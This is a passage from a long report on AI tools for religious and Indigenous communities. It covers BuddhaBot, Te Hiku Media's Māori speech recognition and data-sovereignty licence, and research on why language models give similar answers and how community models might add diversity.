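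### Which Buddhism the Buddha speaks for

Bhutan's state religion is Tibetan Buddhism, yet by February 2025 BuddhaBot had only the Suttanipata, the Dhammapada and the Udanavarga, all from early Buddhism. Buddhists in Bhutan and Japan also accept Mahayana sutras, such as the Heart Sutra, as the Buddha's word, while Theravada Buddhists do not. A chatbot that speaks as the Buddha but quotes only early scriptures therefore presents a narrower view of his teaching than the one held by the monks testing it.

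The developers planned to add poems by early monks and nuns, monastic rules, Nagarjuna's verses and Pure Land texts. Pure Land Buddhism, which centres on faith in the Buddha Amida, is a major tradition in Japan. The list includes no Zen work, no Tibetan author and no tantric text, although tantra is central to Buddhism in Bhutan. Tibetan teachers traditionally restrict tantric texts to students who have received an initiation, which is a good reason to leave them out, but that reason doesn't apply to the many Tibetan works on philosophy and ethics.

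The list also includes the *Abhidharmakosha*, by the fourth-century scholar Vasubandhu. It explains, and often criticises, the doctrines of the Sarvastivada, a northern Indian school whose central thesis Theravadins rejected. The Japanese version of Kyoto University's announcement classes the text as philosophy of the early Buddhist schools, but the English version calls it "Theravāda philosophy". If the developers used the English label inside BuddhaBot, the tool could present Sarvastivada doctrine as Theravada doctrine.

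They have also built separate chatbots for Vasubandhu and for Shinran, who founded a Japanese Pure Land school in the thirteenth century. Separate chatbots could represent disagreement better than a single "Buddha" chatbot with a larger library. A user could ask each one whether people can reach awakening by their own effort, which Shinran denied, and would know whose view each answer was meant to express. The OpenAI model would still write both answers, so they might sound more alike than the two men's books do.

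### Finding a text and asking a teacher

Readers can usually detect a mistake in Dharmamitra's search because it gives them a passage they can check against the original. Checking takes time and some knowledge of the languages, so the search mainly helps scholars and serious students. BuddhaBot-Plus helps people who want immediate advice about a problem such as jealousy and won't read the Udanavarga themselves. It has to choose which teaching fits each person, as a teacher would, but without a teacher's knowledge of the student.

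Peter Hershock, a practising Buddhist at the East-West Center in Honolulu, told AP that effort is crucial to Buddhist spirituality and that it is dangerous for AI to offer to remove some of it. His objection resembles the Haredi one to push-button Torah, and applies more to BuddhaBot than to Dharmamitra's search, which still leaves the reader with a text to study. Kumagai's team has gone further towards replacing the teacher by putting BuddhaBot-Plus into Buddharoid, a humanoid robot that can walk and press its palms together. The team built the robot in response to feedback from Bhutan about the importance of a physical form, according to Nation Thailand's *Japanese researchers unveil Buddhist AI robot to assist monks*. Kumagai wants people to use it alongside monks first.

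Dharmamitra has also begun to answer questions directly. Its developers trained a chat model, *gemma-2-mitra-chat*, on about 5,000 questions and answers on Buddhism. They drew the answers from sources, then removed the references so that the model would learn to answer from memory. The newer *mitra-qwen35-it*, which the project recommends to people who want to talk to its models, also answers from memory. Someone who asks it what emptiness means may get a good explanation, but will have to use Dharmamitra's search to find out which canon or school it came from.

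## Te Hiku Media: Māori control of speech data

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and technology organisation in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Five iwi (tribes) of the region own it. It makes software that transcribes recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Outsiders can train models on most of the religious texts in the earlier cases, which are in print or online, but Te Hiku works from its own recordings and does not release them openly.

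### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990. According to its *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), one of its programmes featured interviews with elders, mainly so that listeners could hear the language of the Far North. By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of audio. Staff started transcribing interviews and tagging phrases unique to the region, but this was so slow that they decided to train a computer to do it.

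A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and few existed in Māori. In a public campaign, Te Hiku asked people to record phrases and offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (helentodd, 2022), a repost of a magazine feature, reports that performing-arts troupes and canoe-racing teams competed, and that one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. Te Hiku collected 310 hours in ten days. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), an article for the chip company Nvidia, puts the number of speakers at more than 2,500, an average of about seven minutes each.

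The first recogniser used DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. Te Hiku later used Nvidia's NeMo toolkit to train a new model from scratch for both Māori and New Zealand English. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that this model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion in the largest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Te Hiku therefore controls the recordings, the weights and the terms of use, while neither Longbeard nor Ansari's team controls all three. Te Hiku could do this because its model only has to recognise speech.

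Developers measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Lee reports 92% accuracy.

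NZ Herald (2024) repeated a claim that Te Hiku's tools are the best in the world. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Te Hiku uses its own test, Te Taumata, and keeps it private to protect the community's control of its language. Te Hiku had good reason to write its own test, because the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used public test, has only four speakers reading translated Wikipedia sentences, some of them ungrammatical. The translator rendered "heavy traffic" using a word for something physically or emotionally heavy. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, recorded in interviews and at community gatherings.

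As Te Hiku's model improved on elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues see this as further evidence that FLEURS is a poor test, because it contains no speech like the elders'. They may be right, but a model that had adapted too closely to Te Hiku's own archive could show the same pattern.

### One spelling for several pronunciations

Many Māori speakers pronounce the *wh* in *whakarongo* ("listen") like an English *f*, while native speakers in the Far North commonly say *hakarongo*, but everyone writes *whakarongo*. A transcript in standard spelling therefore lets someone search for the word and find speakers from every region, but only the recording shows how each of them said it. Transcripts preserve regional words and idioms better, because these also differ in writing.

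Te Hiku's recogniser had always turned the northern pronunciation into the standard spelling. A new version made fewer errors overall but started writing *haka mua* for *whakamua* ("forward"). *Haka* means to perform or dance, and the two words together make no sense. The overall error rate can hide such a fault. In a test of 10,000 words, 50 such mistakes would add 100 errors, since each involves one wrong word and one extra word. If the new version also corrected 300 other errors, its error rate would fall by two percentage points even though northern speakers got worse transcripts.

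Te Hiku's language specialists found the fault by reading the output, and the team refused to release the model until it was fixed. They tolerated a confusion between *ko* and *kua* because either word was grammatical in those sentences. Leoni and colleagues suspect that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write *h* wherever the sound occurred. They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech from the public campaign, with speakers from many regions, and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages.

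The people who noticed the mistake came from the community it affected, and they had the authority to stop the release. Speakers from other regions have less assurance that mistakes affecting them will be caught. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata favours the Far North. In Tūhoe country, on the other side of the North Island, many speakers say *n* where the standard spelling has *ng*. Te Hiku does not appear to have published error rates by region, so it is unclear how well its model transcribes these speakers.

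The University of Auckland's sound archive has been trying the software on different regional dialects, according to the university's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024). The public broadcaster RNZ's terms for a project with Te Hiku include a review of how the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use, according to its *Media Releases*.

Te Hiku also has to choose which generation's speech to favour. Its main aim is to restore the sound of native speakers who grew up with little English at home, and the part of Te Taumata that measures this has four speakers, all born before 1930. When the model improved on their speech, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues call this loss acceptable because the community prioritises the elders' sound. But they also expect younger speakers and learners to use the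 technology most, and some of those users might choose differently.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their languages and their knowledge according to their own laws and customs. In Business Day's *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (2023), the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru compares data to land and natural resources. New Zealand's Human Rights Commission wants the principle to be central to AI policy, according to RNZ's *Human Rights Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026). Te Tiriti is the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840.

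Te Hiku applies the principle through its Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. During the campaign it told contributors that they still owned their audio. The licence works quite differently from an ordinary open licence:

| | Kaitiakitanga licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
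| Who may use the material | People whose request Te Hiku accepts | Anyone |
| For what | Uses that respect the people the data came from | Any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Who decides | Te Hiku, following *tikanga* (Māori custom) | Nobody, once the material is released |
| What users owe | Benefits go back to the source of the data | Credit to the creator |

Te Hiringa Mahara, a government mental health commission, lets anyone copy and adapt most of its website under the terms in *Manatārua Copyright*, so a company could train a model on it without asking. Sefaria's open data similarly lets developers make tools that Sefaria itself would not. Te Hiku rejects open release, so it can refuse such developers. Its reason is that large companies have the money and equipment to benefit from open data, while most Māori do not.

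Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023). Outsiders can also use some of its tools without receiving the recordings. For example, a developer with an access token can send audio to its Papa Reo service and get a transcript back (NZILBB, *Papa Reo*). Taiuru's *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021) proposes five variants of the Kaitiakitanga License, and a government innovation lab made the licence the default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

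The trustees represent five Far North iwi, but people from around the country contributed to the campaign. A Waikato speaker's voice may therefore help train a model whose guardians represent other iwi. Contributors evidently trusted Te Hiku with their recordings, but a licence based on custom also has to account for differences in custom between iwi.

### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper as a free download in September 2022. The company trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Te Hiku's staff objected in a blog post, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions, quoted by Willison (2023) in *8th February 2023*, were where the makers of such models got Indigenous data,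 who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

These questions apply even if all the audio was publicly accessible. A family might post a recording of an elder for relatives abroad without agreeing to let a company train on it. But Whisper also lets a small Māori group transcribe recordings on its own computer without asking permission from anyone, including Te Hiku.

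In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without the Māori language. Someone pointed out in reply that the request was on the page of an English-only version of Whisper. OpenAI does not appear to have answered Te Hiku's questions publicly, and Te Hiku has since tested a newer Whisper model on Māori.

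Retraining Whisper would not remove the copies people already have. One developer adapted a small version using the Māori recordings in FLEURS, the test that Te Hiku considers full of errors. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* reports a word error rate of about 30% on FLEURS. The Kaitiakitanga licence affects none of this because it covers only what Te Hiku holds.

### New voices and text generation

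Te Hiku has also made a synthetic Māori voice and a pronunciation app called Rongo, and it helped build the pronunciation coach described in the University of Auckland's *Technologies a boost for te reo Māori learning* (2025). Much of the money for this work came from the state, and a community that owns its data and model can still depend on a single funder. In 2019 the government awarded Papa Reo $13 million over seven years, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. The funding started in 2020, so it should end around 2026 or 2027.

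Another group, Kingsley Eng and Te Taka Keegan at the University of Waikato, has built a synthetic voice for a different dialect, that of Waikato-Maniapoto, south of Auckland, using recordings of a language expert from the region. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that other iwi could use it as a template, and that Google supported the work with an unrestricted award. The final voice needed under eight hours of good recordings and can run offline, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A professional Māori language evaluator assessed its pronunciation and naturalness throughout development. Separate regional voices may do more for diversity than a single speech recogniser trained on everyone, because each region could decide how its own voice should sound.

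Te Hiku does not appear to have released a chatbot or any other model that writes text. Such a model is harder to build than a speech model in one respect, because it needs far more text than exists in Māori. A University of Waikato report on a Māori language model examines low-cost ways to adapt an existing model, such as Meta's Llama. Adapting one would mean depending on an outside base model, which Te Hiku avoided in speech recognition.

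### Does control of data protect interpretation?

Speech recognition software transcribes words without interpreting them. Suppose two iwi tell different stories about how a mountain got its name. Te Hiku's software could transcribe both, and its licence could stop a company from training on either. But neither the software nor the licence would determine how a general-purpose assistant explains the name. If the recordings are closed, the assistant will answer from other sources, which may be outsiders' accounts.

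In Te Ao Māori News' *Me rongo te reo o ngā kura Māori i ngā aratohu* (2026), Te Rangihaeata Hare, the principal of a Tūhoe school, fears that AI will teach his pupils views and traditional accounts from outside Tūhoe territory. He says that Tūhoe should be left to teach Tūhoe. Withholding recordings prevents a company from blending Tūhoe accounts with others, but it doesn't keep blended accounts out of the classroom. The school needs rules about which tools pupils use, or a tool that shows whose account they are hearing, to deal with that.

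Controlling access protects a tradition when the tradition has rules about who may learn something. Tibetan teachers restrict tantric texts this way, and Leoni and colleagues say that careful curation lets Te Hiku share some Māori knowledge only with those who should have it. But a guardian may also shut out people who are entitled to the knowledge. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* acknowledges that communities sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own members, which stops it from passing to the next generation. About 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so an archive available only in Kaitāia would be of little use to most of them. Te Hiku therefore puts much of its material on its own website.

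### What withholding costs

General-purpose models probably handle Māori worse because Te Hiku does not share its recordings. Te Hiku has 5,000 hours of training audio, including English, with transcripts checked by specialists. That is more than three times the amount of Māori audio used to train Whisper. Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English as an experiment and greatly reduced its errors, according to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*. Te Hiku said it would not use such a model in production, for ethical reasons. Nobody appears to have measured how much a general model would improve if it were trained on the full archive.

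Some of this disadvantage falls on Māori speakers, since many of them use Google's and OpenAI's products anyway. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, told NZ Herald that these companies still lag in pronunciation. Te Hiku's recordings could help them improve, but he thinks the bigger problem is that no proficient speakers help make the tools. More data also might not preserve dialects. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, argues in Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026) that big companies take the language and standardise it into one format. She offers no measurements, but the *haka mua* fault is a plausible example of how this happens. A larger body of speech outweighed a regional pattern until someone who knew the dialect corrected it.

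According to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026), Google and Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, worked together on how Google Maps pronounces the names of towns and cities, and the commission acts as guardian of the word list. People can report mistakes on the commission's website. This compromise reaches far more people than a separate Māori app would, and the commission keeps some control over the data. But the new voice has a single generic New Zealand accent, so drivers in the Far North may hear their towns' names pronounced correctly by the national standard, though not as local elders say them.

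## Experiments that trace similar answers back to base models

Unlike Te Hiku's speech recogniser, most tools that write answers start from another organisation's base model, so any tendencies those models share may pass into Catholic, Muslim and Jewish tools alike. Ansari's developers acknowledge that Western values in their base model could carry over in this way. Several research groups have measured how similar general-purpose models are, and one has tried to find where in training the similarity begins. They did not test religious texts, so their findings apply to religious tools only by analogy.

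### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers compare thousands of answers using an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers. They treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows. By this measure, two texts are almost the same if the cosine is near 1 and have little in common if it is near 0. If a language model answers one question 50 times, the answers form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The average cosine of those pairs measures how repetitive the language model is.

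The cosine score depends on subject and wording as well as meaning. A Shafi'i would accept the sentence "The law prescribes a funeral prayer for someone buried elsewhere", and a Hanafi would accept the same sentence with "does not prescribe". The two sentences would probably still get a high score because they share a subject and most of their words. A high score therefore doesn't show that two answers about Islamic law give the same ruling.

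### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In the best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the AllFaith benchmark also used. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and discuss 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

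Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers from all 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, but they came from about eight models on average.

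The same paper suggests one way training could reduce variety. Twenty-five people rated each answer in a large set, and they often disagreed about which answers were better. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. A reward model could therefore push an assistant towards one of several answers that people like equally. The same problem could presumably arise with a question that has four accepted Sunni rulings.

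### Similar compared with what?

Answers to the same question naturally resemble one another because they share a subject, a language and roughly a length. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2, but they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief.

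These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore repeated themselves more than the shared question would explain, but by less than the original comparison suggests. Two different ideas would score about 0.71, which is the bottom of the original range for similarity between two companies' models.

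Counting ideas gives stronger evidence of sameness, at least for one prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in answers about time, and it found a river in 90% of the original answers and 80.5% of answers from 15 mostly newer models. They had also tried 11 other topics, and "time" was among the least varied. Rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet, made the answers less similar by the cosine measure but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

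It is also unclear how many people would write that time is a river. The image is at least as old as Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people. They gave 102 people and seven models from different companies three standard creativity tests. Participants had to think of uses for common objects, write chains of associated words, and list ten unrelated words. The scores here are average distances between participants' answers (1 minus the cosine), so a higher number means more variety:

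| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chains of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that other users were getting similar answers. The gap in variety between models and people narrowed to 0.708 against 0.850 when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, so part of it came from the form of the answers. Five of Meta's Llama models were barely more alike than models from unrelated makers, so switching companies made little difference.

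A system prompt asking for bold, original answers raised the models' variety on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576. A prompt asking for bland ones raised it to 0.492, so some of the improvement may come from changing the usual prompt in any way. The models' age probably doesn't explain the result. They date from 2024, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' newer sample, the average similarity of one model's answers to the same prompt was still about 0.8.

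### Sharing the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests models on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, unlike creative tests, where every answer may be acceptable. On a test of 71 models with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a harder test of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

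Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same underlying design. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, although the models may have known some of the outcomes from their training data.

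Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model grades another, as in several of the religious benchmarks. Suppose a religious chatbot and the model grading it are both wrong on 20 questions. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the grader will mark 12 of those answers correct. FiqhQA reduced this risk by giving its grader, GPT-4o, a reference ruling for each question, but the risk remains when a grader relies on its own knowledge of a tradition.

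Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such agreement means that models share anything unusual. (Garg was also an author of the earlier paper.) Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time, so they would match on 58% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. They still average 70%, but now the expected match is:

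- easy questions: 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%
- hard questions: 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5%
- all questions: 70.5%

A researcher who ignored how hard the questions were would see 12 points of unexplained agreement between two unrelated models. The same can happen with wrong answers if one wrong option is especially plausible. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

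This correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the method treated the questions they all got wrong as difficult and found almost no excess agreement. The similarity appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models, so similarity is hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

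In a test of religious law, the choice of baseline would affect how shared errors are explained. If every model gives the wrong Maliki ruling on some point, the question may be hard, or the models may all have been trained on too little Maliki law. A correction for difficulty would attribute the error to difficulty in both cases. Maliki users would get the wrong ruling either way, but better training text would be the obvious remedy only in the second case.

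### When the similarity begins

Companies turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. They first fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, which is called instruction training. They then train it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. In the models discussed here, a last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured similarity after each stage. They used Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions and four models whose developers had released the intermediate versions:

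| Model | After instruction training | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 (32B) | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 (8B) | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 (70B) | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers were already strikingly similar after instruction training and that later stages added only a little. That describes the OLMo models well but fits Tülu less well. After instruction training, Tülu's similarity scores were close to the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and they rose by almost 0.1 during preference training. However, the questions that produced the most uniform answers after one stage mostly did so again after the next, as one would expect if the later stages strengthened existing tendencies.

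The table has no column for the base models because they only continue a text and don't reliably follow instructions. The scores therefore can't show whether instruction training created the similarity or uncovered something already in the base models.

### The sandwich experiment

To separate these explanations, Fortier and colleagues instruction-trained the base version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected for those topics, so the examples taught the model the form of a metaphor without teaching it what to compare time with.

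They then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers. Since the new examples had not supplied these images, the preferences probably came from the base model.

Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples and repeated the training. When they added the model's most common image for a topic, it then appeared in 48–92% of answers, depending on the topic, but when they added its sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. They also tried food images, which the model had never used for these topics, including one that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not adopt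 any of them, and 48% of its metaphors about time were still about rivers.

The "one example" about the sandwich was used in training 14 times, because Fortier and colleagues ran through the examples repeatedly and kept the version of the model from the fourteenth pass. In a separate test on "time", they put several copies of an implausible metaphor into the training set. Five to seven copies were enough to make the model use the metaphor, which means it had been trained on it 70 to 98 times.

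These runs adjusted only a small set of added weights, a cheaper method that many small organisations would use. Fortier and colleagues repeated the main test while adjusting all the weights, and the model again never used the food images. But the examples did make the most common image for each topic less frequent, and the share of nostalgia metaphors that used photographs fell by 47 percentage points. Examples may therefore weaken a model's default answer even when the model doesn't adopt the ideas in them.

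### Getting base models to converge

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models with no instruction training at all. They took one each from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and Alibaba (Qwen), and gave them the start of a sentence to complete. When the text was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the continuations were varied, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. The researchers then put a chatbot's cheerful opening, "Sure! Happy to help", in front of the same text. The models now had clear favourites:

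| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three models used the same image most often for doubt, and they also shared one for language. For nostalgia, each model had a different favored image. On another topic, Llama most often used a river, while the other two used a thief. A model can therefore be very repetitive without using the same images as other models.

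The favourites in these base models may not come only from human writing. The web now contains much text by earlier chatbots, and an opening such as "Sure! Happy to help" could lead a base model to imitate that text. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this with Qwen3, which converged with less prompting, perhaps because its pretraining included more assistant-style text. They did not examine any model's pretraining text. In a preliminary analysis, how often an image appeared in such text did not by itself predict which image a model would prefer.

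Another version of the test replaced the cheerful opening with three example metaphors. When the examples were familiar, such as love as a drug, 82% of Llama's metaphors about time used a river and 17% a thief. With less conventional examples, the share using a river fell to 27%, and 71% used one of 26 other images. Llama had evidently learned many ways to describe time, and a few lines in the prompt elicited them far more easily than the sandwich example had changed the model's preferences.

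*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) attributes similar answers more to what companies do after pretraining. It cites many studies that identify this later training as the main cause of less varied output. Its own study of climate solutions treats the base models of eight families as the more diverse starting point and measures which topics gain or lose prominence afterwards. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a base model can produce varied text but still give a narrow set of answers when it writes like an assistant, and companies then train it to write like an assistant all the time.

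Later training can also change which of a base model's preferences is strongest. The base Llama model's most common image for language was a bridge, but after Fortier and colleagues' instruction training it was a map. This would fit Israelsen and colleagues' suspicion that later training shapes assistants' advice about changing religion. If Fortier and colleagues are right, a community could not fully avoid the sameness by starting from a base model instead of a finished assistant, because many of the old preferences would return as soon as it taught the model to answer questions.

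### How much repetition a canon provides

Suppose a Hanafi seminary fine-tunes a base model on a few hundred questions and answers, including one about the funeral prayer for someone buried elsewhere. If the model already answers fairly often that the law does not prescribe this prayer, that one example might make this its usual answer. An opinion that the model almost never gives would be harder to teach. The minority Shafi'i view that touch without desire leaves ablution intact might be one such opinion, and a single example of it could have little effect.

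The comparison is loose. Fortier and colleagues chose food because it was implausible, whereas a minority legal opinion comes with reasons that may fit other things the model has learned. They tested five topics for metaphors, fine-tuned one fairly small model and used fewer than 1,000 training examples. They acknowledge that the much larger training sets companies use might produce different results. They also did not test continued pretraining, in which the builders of models such as Fanar and DictaLM add around 100 billion tokens of new text.

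A canon used in that way would supply far more than seven repetitions. Manuals, commentaries and collections of fatwas restate the same rulings, so large-scale training on them might well change a model's defaults. But hundreds of later books may restate an accepted ruling, while the rejected view appears in only a few places. Jewish texts describe Hillel's way of lighting Hanukkah lamps as the practice to follow, so a model trained on them would probably learn it as the default and Shammai's as a rare alternative.

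Such training could make a Jewish model differ more from a general-purpose one while doing little to preserve minority opinions in Jewish law. The builders could add extra copies of the dissenting passages, as Fortier and colleagues did with a metaphor. They would then have to decide how many copies of each dissent to add, and too many could make a rejected ruling look like the accepted one.

### Choices that people leave to the model

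These experiments mostly measure what a model does when nobody specifies the answer. Someone who asked for a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich would get one, and someone who asks for the Hanafi ruling is more likely to get it. How much a model's defaults matter depends on how much people leave unspecified. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, provides evidence on this from 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

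After the release of ChatGPT, the programs became more alike in wording, such as the names of variables and the commands for loading data. Burtch found no comparable change in how contestants approached the problem. Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable, and many had long used 42 as a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel. By May 2026, the share of seeded programs that used 42 had risen to 91.9%.

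Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the model which method they want and leave it to fill in the rest. If he is right, a rise in similarity doesn't always mean a loss of ideas. But by one of his two measures, approaches were also slightly more alike in contests where more of the programs had comments that seemed AI-written. The increase was about half as large as the increase for wording. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a method that others have missed.

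Someone who asks a chatbot how to wash before prayer has no such incentive, and may not know there is a choice. Burtch expects approaches to converge more when people leave the method to the model or assume its choice will be better than theirs, and a beginner who asks for "the ruling" does both.

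## Experiments that add community models or outside documents to a shared model

Someone who asks for "the ruling" gets the model's default answer, so a developer who wants other views to appear has to supply them. Researchers have tried this with small models trained on different communities' writings, documents retrieved by search, and training examples chosen to differ from one another. Their experiments covered political news, opinion surveys, historical topics and everyday questions, but not scripture or religious law.

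### CommunityLM

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models trained on partisan tweets could predict which party's voters gave higher ratings to each of 30 public figures and groups in a national survey. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on 4.7 million tweets from Republicans and another on 4.7 million from Democrats, identifying users' parties by the politicians they followed. They gave each model openings such as "Joe Biden is the", collected 1,000 continuations, and used another program to rate each one as positive, neutral or negative.

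The models' predictions were right 97% of the time, but searching the tweets for people's surnames and rating the results gave the right answer for 28 of the 30 (93%), so the models added little. In one check, about two-thirds of the tweets the models generated were copies from their training data.

After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's three most likely next words were "liar", "joke" and "hero", in that order. "Hero" was also the Democratic model's most likely word. An average score for each party does not show this disagreement among Republicans. The researchers acknowledge that such a model risks erasing individual voices, and recommend it only as a starting point for understanding a community's views.

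### How Modular Pluralism combines community models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, had several small "community models" comment on a question before a large model answered it. They made six of these by fine-tuning a model on news and social media posts from the American left, centre and right. The large model can belong to a company that keeps its weights secret. It uses the comments in one of three ways:

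- It summarises all the comments in a single answer.
- It picks the comment that best fits a value or group the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It answers a multiple-choice question once for each comment, and the software averages the resulting probabilities, giving each community a weight.

A religious tool could use the summary to survey the schools of law, and the choice of one comment to answer for a named school. The effect of averaging is less obvious. Suppose there were community models for the Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i schools, and someone asked whether touching his wife breaks wudu. With invented numbers, the large model might give these probabilities:

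| | Never breaks it | Only with desire | Always breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hanafi comment | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After the Maliki comment | 10% | 85% | 5% |
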